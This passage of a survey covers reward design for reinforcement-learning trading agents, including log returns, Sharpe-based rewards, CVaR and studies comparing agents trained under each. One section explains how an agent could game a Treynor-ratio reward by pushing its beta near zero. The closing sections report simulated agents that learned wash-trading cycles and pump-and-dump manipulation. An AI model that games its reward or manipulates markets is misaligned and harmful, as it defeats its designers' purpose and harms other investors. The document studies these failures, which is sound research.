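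The log strategy's long-run advantage may also come too late to be useful. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the strategy can need a great many rounds to outperform others when the risks are high, as they are in many business ventures.

*A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) defends Kelly investing but accepts that Samuelson's points are theoretically correct. One of them is that a Kelly investor can lose heavily however long and favourable the sequence of bets. Ziemba illustrates this with 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, each with an expected gain of 14% of the stake. The investor starts with $1,000 and, in the worst simulation, ends with $18. The median final wealth was $17,269, and 166 simulations ended with more than $100,000.

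An investor who staked half as much had a lower median of $8,043, but lost more than half the starting money in about 1% of the simulations, compared with about 8% for the full Kelly stake. Ziemba notes that this "half-Kelly" strategy at least approximately maximises the average of −1/W, which agrees with the 12.5% stake in the coin bet.

Samuelson's objection seems decisive against treating log wealth as everyone's goal, but it does not rule out using log returns for an investor who wants high typical growth and can tolerate the falls along the way. A designer who chooses log returns because they are easy to add up has still chosen an attitude to risk for the investor.

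### Ergodicity economics

The physicist Ole Peters rejects the idea that the logarithm expresses a taste for risk. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time in a single run equals its expected value across many runs. The change in wealth in the coin bet is not ergodic, because its expected value grows while wealth falls towards zero in almost every run with everything staked. Log returns at a fixed stake are ergodic. Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, argues that paying attention to this difference resolves many puzzles in economics in an "empirically testable way".

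On this view, the right transformation of wealth depends on how wealth changes. If an agent always stakes $10 in the coin bet and can go into debt, its average gain per round over a single long run approaches the expected 50 cents, so no logarithm is needed.

Peters and Adamou go further in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) and claim that people who maximise expected utility are certain to lose utility over time unless their utility function matches the way their wealth changes. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the cautious investor who stakes 12.5% in the coin bet will almost certainly gain both wealth and utility in the long run, though more slowly than the Kelly investor.

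Economists have responded sharply. *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) criticised Peters in the journal that had published his article. *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) argues that the approach has produced few testable implications and cannot be falsified. The two sides disagree about whether the arithmetic of the coin bet explains how people choose, but neither needs to dispute the arithmetic itself. A designer can use log returns without settling this disagreement.

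The idea identifies a limitation of some standard methods. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* points out that even methods that maximise average reward over an infinite run take an expected value. If the reward is the change in wealth, an agent using them would therefore also stake everything on the coin bet.

The same paper's opening example is less persuasive as a case against expected return. A delivery robot earns 90 points for each delivery by a direct route, with a 1% chance of being destroyed each time, or 80 points by a safe route. For a single trip, the direct route has the higher average, at about 89 points. But a destroyed robot earns nothing afterwards, so the safe route has the higher expected total once the robot has 23 or more deliveries to make, and an ordinary reward is enough to favour it.

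## Rewards adjusted for risk

The log return includes a fixed penalty for risk, so an investor who wants a different balance between profit and risk needs another reward. The most widely used measure of that balance is the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average excess return divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. The excess return is the portfolio's return minus the risk-free return, which we take to be zero here.

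The Sharpe ratio describes a whole period, and the ratios of shorter periods do not add up to it. Suppose a portfolio gains 0.1% and 0.3% on two days, then 1% and 3% on the next two. Each pair of days has a Sharpe ratio of 2. The ratio for all four days is only 0.96, because the difference between the two pairs increases the standard deviation.

Some designers accept this mismatch. The portfolio agent in *Self-supervised Clipped-objective Reinforcement Leaning Framework for Risk-aware Portfolio Management* (2026) receives a Sharpe ratio as its immediate reward in every period. Others reward the agent only once, at the end of a run. *Time your hedge with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Benhamou, Saltiel and colleagues, 2020) considers rewards of this kind, including the final Sharpe ratio. Its training data covers at least seven years of daily prices, so the agent makes well over a thousand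 decisions for a single reward.

### The differential Sharpe ratio

In 1998 John Moody and colleagues proposed rewarding each step by how much it changes a running Sharpe ratio. Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues use this reward in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (2023) to train agents that divide money between cash and sectors of the US stock market.

The calculation keeps two running averages, A for the portfolio return and B for its square. After a portfolio return of R, each average moves a small fraction η of the way towards the latest value:

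new A = A + η·dA, where dA = R − A

new B = B + η·dB, where dB = R² − B

The running variance is B − A², so the running Sharpe ratio is S = A/(B − A²)^(1/2). To see how the latest step affects S, we differentiate with respect to η at η = 0:

D = dA/(B − A²)^(1/2) − A(dB − 2A·dA)/(2(B − A²)^(3/2))

The first term comes from the change in the mean and the other from the change in the variance. Putting them over a common denominator gives the differential Sharpe ratio:

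D = (B·dA − A·dB/2)/(B − A²)^(3/2)

The step changes S by approximately ηD. Sood and colleagues set η to about 1/252, because a year has about 252 trading days.

The table gives the reward D when B = 0.0005. After a good run, A is 0.01 and the running Sharpe ratio is 0.5. After a bad run, A is −0.01 and the ratio is −0.5.

| Latest portfolio return | Reward after a good run | Reward after a bad run |
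|---|---|---|
| −10% | −12.81 | 0.31 |
| −5% | −5 | −1.25 |
| 0% | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3% | 1 | 2.75 |
| 5% | 1.25 | 5 |
| 10% | −0.31 | 12.81 |

After a good run, the reward is highest at R = B/A, which is 5% here. A gain of 10% earns the same reward as no gain because it raises the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean.

After a bad run, the ratio of return to risk is below zero, and a wider spread of portfolio returns brings it closer to zero. A 10% loss therefore earns a better reward than a 5% loss. This gives the agent a reason to gamble, because large gains and large losses both raise the ratio.

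The same 10% gain can earn a reward of −0.31 or 12.81, so the reward is Markov only if the state includes A and B. The state that Sood and colleagues describe contains the current holdings, 60 days of asset returns and three measures of market volatility, but not the averages A and B. The agent cannot work them out from this information, because they also depend on its past holdings.

Abbade and Costa (2026), in *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, use a simpler form. If R is z standard deviations above A, the main part of their reward is z − Sz²/2, which omits the S/2 term in the full formula. This omission can change which policy is best over a whole run because earlier trades determine S, even though the latest trade cannot affect it.

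Without discounting, the rewards multiplied by η sum to roughly the change in the running ratio over the run. In a ten-year run with η = 1/252, about 86% of the weight in the final ratio falls on the last two years. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (2025) argues more generally that the reward is inconsistent with the actual Sharpe ratio, which could lead agents to learn worse policies.

### The Sharpe ratio does not set the stake

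The coin bet from the previous section has a mean gain of 5% and a standard deviation of 45%. Staking everything gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.05/0.45 = 0.11. Staking a tenth of one's wealth divides both numbers by ten, so the ratio is still 0.11. The Sharpe ratio therefore can't distinguish a cautious stake from one that ruins almost everyone in the long run.

The differential version does not solve this problem. Suppose an agent has staked the same percentage for so long that A and B fully reflect it. Its expected next reward is then highest if it stakes that percentage again, whether it is 30% or 60%. The reward therefore favours keeping the stake steady, but does not favour any particular level.

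This may not matter to an investor who uses the agent to choose among strategies and decides separately how much to invest. If the agent has to choose the stake itself, the designer can subtract a penalty of half λ times the variance from the mean. For a stake of f, this gives

0.05f − ½λ × 0.2025f²

which is largest at f = 0.247/λ. With λ = 1 the agent stakes about 25%, almost exactly the Kelly stake, and with λ = 2 it stakes about half as much. The designer has to choose λ to match the investor's attitude to risk.

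### Penalties for losses and drawdowns

The standard deviation counts an unexpectedly large gain as a risk, while downside deviation counts only losses. Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, define downside deviation as the root mean square of the losses, counting each period without a loss as zero. The Sortino ratio divides the average portfolio return by the downside deviation.

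Liu and Yang derive a differential version the same way as for the Sharpe ratio. If A and the downside deviation are both 0.01, portfolio returns of 3%, 5% and 10% give rewards of 2.5, 4.5 and 9.5, so the agent has no reason to avoid large gains. Losses of 5% and 10% give rewards of −18 and −60.5.

Small differences in the definition of downside risk can matter a great deal. Benhamou and colleagues measure it by the standard deviation of returns on losing days alone. By this measure, an agent that loses exactly 2% on every losing day has no downside risk, however often it loses.

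Subtracting a weighted downside deviation from the mean, instead of dividing the mean by it, leads to all-or-nothing behaviour. In the coin bet, a stake of f has a mean gain of 0.05f and a downside deviation of about 0.28f. If the weight is below about 0.18, the agent stakes everything, and if it is higher, the agent holds cash. No weight produces a moderate stake, because the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the stake. A variance penalty can, because variance grows with the square of the stake.

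Srivastava and colleagues include downside deviation in a reward with four terms. They argue that a single measure such as the Sharpe ratio can encourage reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. But another of their terms, the Treynor ratio, also creates an opportunity for reward hacking. It divides the annual excess portfolio return by beta, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. To show that this term cannot grow without limit, they assume that beta stays above a positive minimum, such as 0.3. An agent that can bet on some shares rising and others falling could bring its beta close to zero, and even a tiny profit would then earn a very large reward.

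Many investors worry most about drawdown, the fall in wealth from its highest earlier value. The Sterling ratio divides the average portfolio return by the largest drawdown. Liu and Yang consider this ratio cumbersome to optimise and use downside deviation instead, but returns with the same downside deviation can have different drawdowns. The previous section's two runs of ten wins and ten losses both have a downside deviation of 7%, because the order of the losses does not affect that measure, but their largest drawdowns are 10% and 65%.

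Abbade and Costa subtract a penalty proportional to the square of each increase in drawdown. If the drawdown grows by 10 percentage points in one day, the penalty is 100 units. If it grows by 1 point a day for ten days, the total penalty is only 10 units, so the agent has much less reason to avoid a slow decline than a crash.

The designer can penalise the largest drawdown exactly by including the current drawdown and the largest one so far in the state. The agent then receives a penalty whenever its drawdown exceeds the previous maximum. After a 30% drawdown, however, it can recover to a new peak and lose up to 30% again without further penalty.

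An agent can avoid all these penalties by holding cash, so it may learn not to trade if the penalties are too heavy.

### Variance over a whole run

The variances so far measure how much portfolio returns differ from step to step. A designer might instead want the total at the end of a run to be predictable. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a coin flip determines whether the agent receives 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. Suppose the agent's score is the mean of its total minus c times the variance of the total.

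An agent that always takes 1 ends with 1 or 2, so its score is 1.5 − 0.25c. An agent that offsets the coin, taking 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, always ends with 1, so its score is 1. If c is above 2, offsetting the coin is the better policy. But the agent must remember the coin's result to offset it, and without memory the best it can do is always take 1.

A penalty on the variance between steps favours the opposite behaviour. If we pool the two payments over many runs, the offsetting agent receives 1 half the time, so its variance is 0.25. The agent that always takes 1 receives 1 three-quarters of the time, so its mean is higher and its variance is lower, at 0.19. A designer who wants low variance therefore has to specify whether to reduce the variance of the total reward or the variance between steps.

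Bowling and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the temporal γ-indifference axiom and recommend adding information to the state. If the state includes the coin's result, a reward for ending with exactly 1 makes offsetting the best policy. But a variance penalty also violates the independence axiom, and adding information to the state does not fix this. Suppose c = 4 and the agent has a free lottery ticket with a half chance of paying 2. The ticket's mean and variance are both 1, so keeping it scores −3, while throwing it away scores 0. Independence requires the agent to prefer keeping the ticket, because a certain 2 scores more than a certain 0.

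### Plans that the agent later abandons

Suppose again that c = 4, and that the coin flip has just given a reward of 1. The agent planned to take 0 next, but no uncertainty remains, so the variance is zero whatever it does. Taking 0 gives a total of 1 and taking 1 gives 2, so if the agent recalculates its best plan, it takes 1.

This is called time inconsistency. The person who planned to wait for $110 but took $100 when the day came had the same problem. An agent that replans in this way always takes 1, whatever reward the coin gives. It scores 0.5 when judged from the start of the run, but would have scored 1 if it had stuck to the plan.

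Time inconsistency is a problem for dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a task. In the coin example, it would choose 1 after either result and miss the offsetting policy. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ma, Liu and Xia, 2025) describes dynamic programming as invalid for most risk measures, including variance.

The designer could score the agent on complete runs during training and then make it keep to the policy it learned. In this example, the agent would then refuse a free reward of 1 after a lucky start. Few investors would want this, so the problem seems to be the variance penalty, not the replanning.

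### Exponential utility

In 1972, Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied another form of caution, exponential utility, to Markov decision processes. The agent maximises the expected value of −e^(−aG), where G is its total reward and a larger a makes it more cautious. For small a, this is close to maximising the mean minus a/2 times the variance. But a larger total always has a higher utility, so the agent never rejects a free chance of extra reward.

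It also never has a reason to abandon its plan. The utility separates into a factor for past rewards and a factor for future ones:

−e^(−a(past + future)) = e^(−a·past) × (−e^(−a·future))

The past factor is positive and the same for all the agent's options, so it does not affect which one is best. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* cites a 2024 proof by Marthe and colleagues that, in undiscounted tasks of limited length, linear and exponential utilities are the only ones that dynamic programming can optimise without adding to the state.

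The theorem by Skalse and Abate rules out a Markov reward for exponential utility if the discount factor is fixed at 0.5 or more, but the Markov reward theorem allows a different discount for each transition. If the original rewards are undiscounted and never negative, the designer can replace each reward r with a reward of 1 − e^(−ar) and a discount of e^(−ar). With a = 1, two original rewards of 1 are worth 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.632 = 0.865, which equals 1 − e^(−2), the exponential utility of a total reward of 2. The original rewards can't be negative because a negative r would need a discount above 1.

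Ignoring the past can be a drawback for a trading agent. If G is profit in dollars, the agent stakes about 0.25/a dollars on each coin bet, whether it has $1,000 or $1 million. If the designer instead defines G as the sum of log returns, the agent stakes a fixed fraction of its wealth, because it maximises the expected value of −1/W^a, where W is its final wealth divided by its starting wealth. With a = 1, it stakes about 12.5%, like the cautious investor in the previous section.

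Exponential utility also gives enormous weight to rare losses. If G is in dollars and a = 0.1, the term e^(−aG) is about 22,000 times as large for a loss of $100 as for breaking even. A few bad runs can therefore dominate what the agent learns.

### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction τ of runs. Suppose a policy gets a return of 10 in 90% of runs and 0 in the rest. The worst 20% of runs are half 0s and half 10s, so the CVaR at τ = 0.2 is 5. At τ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected return.

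A designer who wants to avoid disasters will want a small τ, but this can easily lead the agent to do nothing. In one round of the coin bet, every stake has a negative CVaR if τ is below 0.9, so the agent holds cash. If τ is above 0.9, it stakes everything. CVaR also ignores how much the policy earns outside the worst cases, so two policies with equally bad worst runs score the same even if one usually earns twice as much.

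During a run, the agent cannot know whether the run will turn out to be among the worst. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* gets round this with a method from a 2011 paper by Bäuerle and Ott, which introduces a target g for the return. The shortfall is the amount by which the return misses the target, or zero if it reaches it. The CVaR is then the largest value, over all possible targets, of

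g − (average shortfall)/τ

In the example, a target of 10 has an average shortfall of 1, which gives 10 − 1/0.2 = 5. Targets of 5 and 0 give only 2.5 and 0.

Once the designer has fixed a target, the agent only has to minimise its average shortfall. It can do this if its state includes a running total, called the stock, that starts at minus the target. After each step, the agent adds the reward to the stock and divides the sum by the discount factor γ to keep past and future rewards on the same scale. Without discounting, the designer can replace each reward with the amount by which it reduces the shortfall. If the target is 10, a first reward of 4 stays at 4, but a second reward of 8 becomes 6 because only 6 of the shortfall is left. The designer then compares the results for different targets.

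The agent has to keep the same target throughout the run. If it chose the best target again after each step, it could abandon its original plan, as in the coin example.

The method's other component, distributional dynamic programming, estimates the whole distribution of returns from each state instead of only the average. One trained agent can then pursue different targets, depending on its starting stock. In one small grid, agents that aimed for returns of 7, 5, 3 and 1 achieved averages of 6.95, 4.98, 3.00 and 1.01. Another grid had a small safe prize and a larger one behind squares that might carry a penalty. The agents chose the safe prize when τ was small and took the risk more often as τ increased.

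Sometimes these agents collected nothing, which is a poor result for any τ. Errors in their estimates made every action look equally good, so they moved at random. Their stock often started below zero, and repeated division by γ pushed it further down until no future reward could make up the difference.

A related experiment trained agents to maximise the average of their best cases, which can be useful in a search where people can discard bad results. When an early failure made the best result impossible, these agents also began to move at random. Their utility was zero for any return below the target, so every return they could still achieve had the same utility.

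*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* proves that, even with the stock added to the state, a reward can express an attitude to risk only if that attitude is an expected utility, meaning an average of some function of the return. A variance penalty is not an expected utility, and neither is CVaR unless the designer fixes the target. In tasks of limited length, distributional dynamic programming can also optimize for some goals that no reward expresses, such as rejecting any policy with a chance of a negative return.

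### Maximising the Sharpe ratio directly

Some recent methods aim to maximize the exact Sharpe ratio. Ma and colleagues do this by solving a series of problems that resemble maximizing reward with a variance penalty. If a policy's mean reward is positive, its Sharpe ratio is above β exactly when its squared mean is greater than β² times its variance. The search can therefore start with any policy whose mean reward is positive, set β to its Sharpe ratio, and look for the policy with the highest value of mean² − β² × variance. If that value is above zero, the new policy has a higher Sharpe ratio, which becomes the next β.

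The table applies this to three policies, starting with X.

| Policy | Mean | Variance | Sharpe ratio | Value at β = 1 | Value at β = 1.5 | Value at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −5 | −12 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | **5** | 0 | −7 |
| Z | 1 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.75 | **0.44** | **0** |

The search moves from X to Y and then to Z, where it stops because no policy has a value above zero. Ma and colleagues prove that their algorithm reaches the best possible ratio, whereas earlier methods could get stuck at a policy that was better only than similar ones. Their ratio uses the variance between steps. They also show that at least one optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness. They exclude policies with no variance because the ratio would divide by zero. The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, which a trader does not know.

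*Recursive Reward Aggregation* keeps the ordinary reward at each step and changes how the agent combines the rewards. The agent can calculate their mean and variance recursively, one reward at a time, so it can estimate the exact Sharpe ratio of the whole run without the approximation in the differential Sharpe ratio. The best next trade can still depend on what the agent has already earned.

The agent in *A Bayesian oriented exploration and reinforcement learning in continuous-time mean-variance portfolio optimization* (2026) has to learn how favourable the market is while it trades. It keeps an estimate of the Sharpe ratio, draws a random value from around that estimate, and chooses its portfolio as if the value were correct. The draws vary less as the agent gathers evidence, so it gradually stops experimenting. If the market's behaviour stays the same, the error in the Sharpe ratio after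 n episodes shrinks roughly in proportion to (log log n)/n.

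## What trading agents learned under different rewards

The formulas for log returns and the Sharpe ratio show which strategy is best under each reward, but a trained agent may not find it, so researchers have to train agents under different rewards and compare the results. In an early dissertation, Filos considered both log returns and the differential Sharpe ratio as rewards for agents trading US and European shares. The reported gains, up to 9.2% in annual portfolio return and 13.4% in the Sharpe ratio, are relative to existing portfolio methods, so they do not show which reward worked better. Later studies compare rewards directly.

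### Managing shares and bonds

In *Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards*, Karzanov, Gulcehre and colleagues (2025) trained agents to improve on the common investment rule of holding 60% shares and 40% bonds. Every two business days, an agent divided its money between shares, government bonds and the 60/40 portfolio itself. The agents learned with PPO and were tested with a 0.25% trading cost. The researchers split the years from 1996 to 2023 into three overlapping phases, each with its own training, validation and test data. They trained 20 agents per phase and averaged their results.

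They compared three rewards. The first was the differential Sharpe ratio, as Sood and colleagues had used it. The second penalised drawdowns, with a limit equal to the benchmark's largest drawdown. The third, their own proposal, was a "regret" reward that compares the agent with an oracle that can see future prices during training. The table gives the annual portfolio return in each test period, with the largest drawdown in brackets.

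| Reward | 2015–2019 | 2020–2021 | 2022–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (60/40 benchmark) | 5.6% (12.2%) | 10.5% (21.6%) | −2.6% (22.5%) |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 5.3% (10.4%) | 9.3% (17.8%) | −2.4% (21.5%) |
| Drawdown | 4.1% (7.3%) | 7.2% (13.4%) | −3.8% (22.4%) |
| Regret | 6.4% (10.8%) | 12.8% (26.6%) | −0.7% (20.5%) |

The differential Sharpe and drawdown rewards produced cautious agents. The drawdown agents had much smaller drawdowns than the benchmark in the first two periods, but they earned less than it in all three. The differential Sharpe agents beat the benchmark's portfolio return only in the last period, by 0.2 percentage points. Their Sharpe ratio was higher than the benchmark's in all three periods, but only slightly in the last two.

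The formula for the drawdown reward helps explain the caution. It multiplies 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), where r is the portfolio return, by a factor that shrinks as the drawdown approaches the limit. If r is a daily return, a gain of 1% instead of a loss of 1% raises the first factor by only about 1%. With a limit of 20%, a drawdown that grows from 5% to 10% cuts the second factor by 32%. The agent therefore has little reason to seek profit except to avoid drawdowns. Beyond the limit, the second factor is negative, so a higher return slightly lowers the reward.

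The regret reward accounts for risk less than it appears to. The oracle picks the allocation with the best Sharpe ratio over the coming weeks, after a small charge for changing the portfolio. The agent's reward is its own average portfolio return over the next 14 business days minus the oracle's. Suppose shares are about to gain 0.10% a day and the 60/40 portfolio 0.07%, and the oracle picks the 60/40 portfolio because it is safer. An agent that copies the oracle gets a reward of 0, while one that holds only shares gets 0.03.

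The agent's choices have almost no effect on the oracle's, so subtracting the oracle's result barely changes which policy is best. Similarly, subtracting the market's log return did not change the best policy in the alpha reward of Neagu and colleagues. The regret reward is therefore mostly a reward for portfolio return over the next 14 days. This fits the results, in which the regret agents earned the most in every test period and had the largest drawdown during the pandemic.

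Agents rewarded only for the current portfolio return overfitted, earning well on the training data but failing to find a profitable strategy for later years. If the regret reward also mainly measures portfolio return, its advantage may come from averaging over 14 days, which makes the reward less noisy. Karzanov and colleagues also tried basing regret on the difference between the agent's and the oracle's Sharpe ratios, which would penalise risk, but agents trained on this version did not learn a useful policy for unseen data.

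### Three rewards and two algorithms

Liu and Yang compared log returns with the differential Sharpe and Sortino ratios as rewards. Their agents traded shares in the 200 largest US companies each month from 2000 to 2020, betting on some to rise and others to fall. They retrained the agents every year on the previous ten years of data, using five random seeds and averaging the resulting holdings into one portfolio.

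They ran the comparison with PPO and again with DDPG, another algorithm for choosing continuous quantities such as portfolio weights.

| Reward | PPO: portfolio return | PPO: Sharpe ratio | DDPG: portfolio return | DDPG: Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log return | **24.58%** | **0.94** | 6.25% | 0.42 |
| Differential Sharpe ratio | 6.29% | 0.41 | −0.89% | 0.03 |
| Differential Sortino ratio | 22.62% | 0.85 | **8.23%** | **0.62** |

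The formula for these portfolio returns gives totals over all 21 years, so even the best return is only about 1% a year. The formula also leaves out trading costs.

Log returns gave the best agent with PPO, but the differential Sortino ratio did better with DDPG on every measure Liu and Yang report, which contradicts their conclusion that log returns were always best. Agents rewarded for their Sharpe ratio ended with the lowest Sharpe ratio under both algorithms. The algorithm mattered about as much as the reward, since the best DDPG portfolio earned a third as much as the best PPO portfolio.

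Liu and Yang suggest that log returns are easier to learn from because the agent's observations are similar to portfolio returns. The differential Sharpe ratio may also be harder to learn from because the agent does not observe the running averages used to compute it. But the differential Sortino ratio also relies on averages the agent does not observe, and it did almost as well as log returns with PPO, so the missing averages cannot be the whole explanation.

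### A Sharpe-based reward without caution

In *Risk-Averse Policies for Natural Gas Futures Trading Using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Hêche, Barakat and colleagues (2025) trained agents to trade contracts for future delivery of natural gas in Europe. An agent could hold up to ten contracts, betting on a rise or a fall, and could buy or sell up to three a day. Its reward was the number of contracts it held times the next price change, divided by the standard deviation of the last ten price changes. The researchers describe this as a reward based on the Sharpe ratio, but found that it improved performance for a reason the name does not suggest.

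The first agents, rewarded for profit alone, did poorly. Standardising the profits in the usual way did not help much, and the first promising results came with the Sharpe-based reward. The paper gives no figures for the earlier attempts, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

Hêche and colleagues measured risk by counting how often an agent held at least seven contracts in a volatile market, as a percentage of the count for the riskiest possible policy. For comparison, a conventional classifier trained to predict whether prices would rise or fall, without accounting for volatility, scored 40%. Of the seven reinforcement-learning agents trained to maximise expected return, one scored 27% and the other six scored between 41% and 61%. The researchers infer that dividing by the standard deviation acted as a form of normalisation and did not make the agents risk-averse.

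An agent rewarded with profit divided by the standard deviation of the price change can still take large positions in a volatile market. Suppose it expects the price to rise by €1 on both a calm day, with a standard deviation of €1, and a volatile day, with a standard deviation of €5. Ten contracts have an expected reward of 10 on the calm day and 2 on the volatile day. Holding fewer would lower the expected reward on either day, so the agent has no reason to be cautious on the volatile day unless the limit on daily trades forces it to choose between the two. The division does stop a few days of huge price swings from dominating what the agent learns, which matters in a market that went through the gas crisis of 2022.

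Hêche and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed the objective from expected return to CVaR, the average return over the worst cases. This made some agents more cautious. With the C51 algorithm, focusing on the worst 10% of cases cut the risk score from 43% to 14% and the average profit by 84%. A second algorithm, IQN, showed a similar trend, but a third showed no clear pattern.

Hêche and colleagues conclude that C51 and IQN could give traders adjustable levels of risk aversion. Risk aversion looks less adjustable in the individual tests than in the averages. The IQN agent that focused on the worst 10% of cases had a risk score of 86% in one of its four tests. In the other three, its risk score and profit were both exactly zero, presumably because it held no contracts. This resembles the coin bet, where an agent maximising CVaR either staked everything or held cash.

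### Traders defined by their rewards

*Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) used different rewards to create three types of trader. Every trader's reward included its profit after costs, divided by recent volatility, minus a penalty for holding the asset during a crash. The "rational arbitrageur" was also penalized for volatility and for trading often. The "manipulator" had a short horizon and received a bonus for every change of position. The "herd-follower" received a bonus for being more than half invested after prices rose and less than half invested after they fell.

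The agents traded three cryptocurrencies, AAVE, ETC and SUI, using hourly prices, and could be fully invested, half invested or out of the market. Aldridge and colleagues trained each type of agent with two algorithms, DQN and REINFORCE, and tested them on about 1,750 hours of data per asset. They examined periods of stress, or hours when a strategy lost more than 2%, and used SHAP to estimate which inputs most influenced each agent.

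| Trader | Spells of stress | Most influential inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrageur | Moderately frequent, limited in length | Fall from the 7-day high, returns on the other two assets, time of day |
| Manipulator | Rarest but longest | Short-term volatility, time of day, current position |
| Herd-follower | Most frequent but short | Price trend over 24 hours, price trend over 4 hours, time of day |

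Two of the arbitrageurs, trained with REINFORCE on AAVE and SUI, ended up holding nothing. Aldridge and colleagues attribute this to the strong volatility penalty and do not count it as rational behaviour. But if the penalty is strong enough, holding nothing earns the most reward. The DQN arbitrageur on AAVE kept trading under the same reward, so at least one of the two algorithms failed to find the best policy, unless the two policies were equally good.

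The evidence for the three patterns is weak. The paper describes the results in one place as averages over five seeds and in another as coming from a single run per configuration. Aldridge and colleagues judged the length of the spells by looking at graphs, and they present the work as a pilot. The name "manipulator" is also misleading, because no agent in the study could move prices. The manipulator is rewarded for trading. Whenever its bonus for changing position exceeds the trading cost divided by volatility, it gains from the change, whatever the price does next.

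The herd-follower's behaviour has a firmer basis. In a theoretical companion paper, Aldridge (2026), in *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets*, proves that a large enough momentum bonus makes trend-following the best policy. The proof covers an agent that is half invested and looks only one step ahead. The weight on the bonus has to exceed

(expected price change + trading cost)/volatility + crash penalty

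where the expected price change counts as positive in either direction. For example, if the agent expects the price to move by 0.2%, trading costs 0.1%, volatility is 1% and the crash penalty is 0.5, any weight above 0.8 is enough. The agent will then buy after a rise even if it expects the price to fall. The result is not surprising, since the condition says that the bonus outweighs everything else in the reward, but it tells a designer how large a bonus is too large.

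Aldridge also shows that the herd-follower's short spells of stress may have little to do with learning. A herd-follower that reacts to the latest price move sells half of a full position after the first bad hour and the rest after the second, so it cannot have a third bad hour. This limit does not strictly apply to the trained agents, because they followed trends over 4 and 24 hours.

The same reward can also lead to different behaviour depending on what other traders do. In the same paper's model of a market where trades move prices, traders who follow the herd have short spells of stress but make the market's falls last longer. Aldridge then added traders that all learn to maximise profit and can follow the herd, trade against it or stay out. Trading against the herd always lost money. When 15% of these traders followed the herd at the start, almost all of them learned to stop. When 40%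 did, 98% ended up following it.

### Learning to manipulate prices

An agent can manipulate a market only if its trades move prices. Experiments on historical data usually rule out manipulation because the recorded prices are fixed. Two studies from July 2026 used simulated markets in which the agent's trades affect prices.

*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) describes a market in which one large investor trades a single stock with 20,000 small investors, most of whom tend to buy after the price has risen. The large investor is a small neural network trained by evolutionary search, which tries many variations of a network and builds on the most successful ones.

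The network learned a cycle that took about 222 days. It bought shares for about 26 days, then spent about 38 days buying and selling at the same time, a practice called wash trading, which pushes the price up in the model. It then sold its shares over about 130 days and waited about 28 days before starting again. Over 2,000 days, its average portfolio return was 38%, while an investor who bought and held lost 33%.

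To check whether the reward had caused the cycles, Zhou and colleagues trained one agent with a bonus for completing cycles and another rewarded only for its final portfolio return. The agent with the bonus completed 8 to 10 cycles, and the one without it completed 6 to 11. Realised profit was 43% with the bonus and 51% without it. Cycling was already the way to make money in this market, so the bonus made little difference to how much the agents cycled.

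The paper's main text describes the main agent as rewarded only for its final portfolio return, but the supplement implies that the agent also received the bonus. The reported ranges come from testing trained agents against 20 random versions of the small investors' behaviour, so they do not show how often newly trained agents would discover the cycles. The cycles also depend on how trades affect prices. In the model, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as much. When Zhou and colleagues changed their market equations to make price changes proportional to order size, self-sustaining cycles disappeared.

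In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) gave an agent 21 steps to trade a stock. It had to start and finish with no shares. Apart from the effect of the agent's own trades, the price moved at random, so the agent could expect to profit only by moving the price.

In the study's market, a tiny order shifts the price lastingly by almost as much as a big order does, but big orders get a worse price. This makes a "pump and dump" possible. For example, an agent could buy 0.07 shares at each of the first 20 steps and sell all 1.4 at the end. With the study's impact parameters, it would pay an average of 0.00075 above the starting price and sell at about 0.00111 above it, for an expected profit of about 0.0005.

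After 500 training episodes with DDPG, the agent had learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything at the last step. Tsaknaki and colleagues tested it in 1,000 new simulations at each of three levels of volatility. It made an average profit of 0.0005 at low and medium volatility, statistically distinguishable from zero. At high volatility, no method made a reliable profit, including those given the market's exact equations.

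They also tested a more traditional method that was given the form of the equations but had to estimate the parameters from data. At medium volatility, this method lost money on average with 500 sample orders and made a small profit with 5,000, though less than the agent. At low volatility, the method with 5,000 orders earned more than the agent. An agent can therefore discover manipulation without a model of the market, and sometimes with less data than a model would need.

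It is less clear that a reward for profit led to this strategy. Tsaknaki and colleagues set the reward for each step to the price times the amount bought, minus a cost that grows with the size of the trade. The agent therefore gets a positive reward for buying, although buying uses up cash. They point out that this explains why it learned to buy first, and that with the opposite sign it sells first and buys back later. The rules force it to sell at the end. The reward and the rules therefore account for much of the pump-and-dump pattern, though the agent still had to find trade sizes small enough to make a profit.

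### Why it is hard to compare rewards

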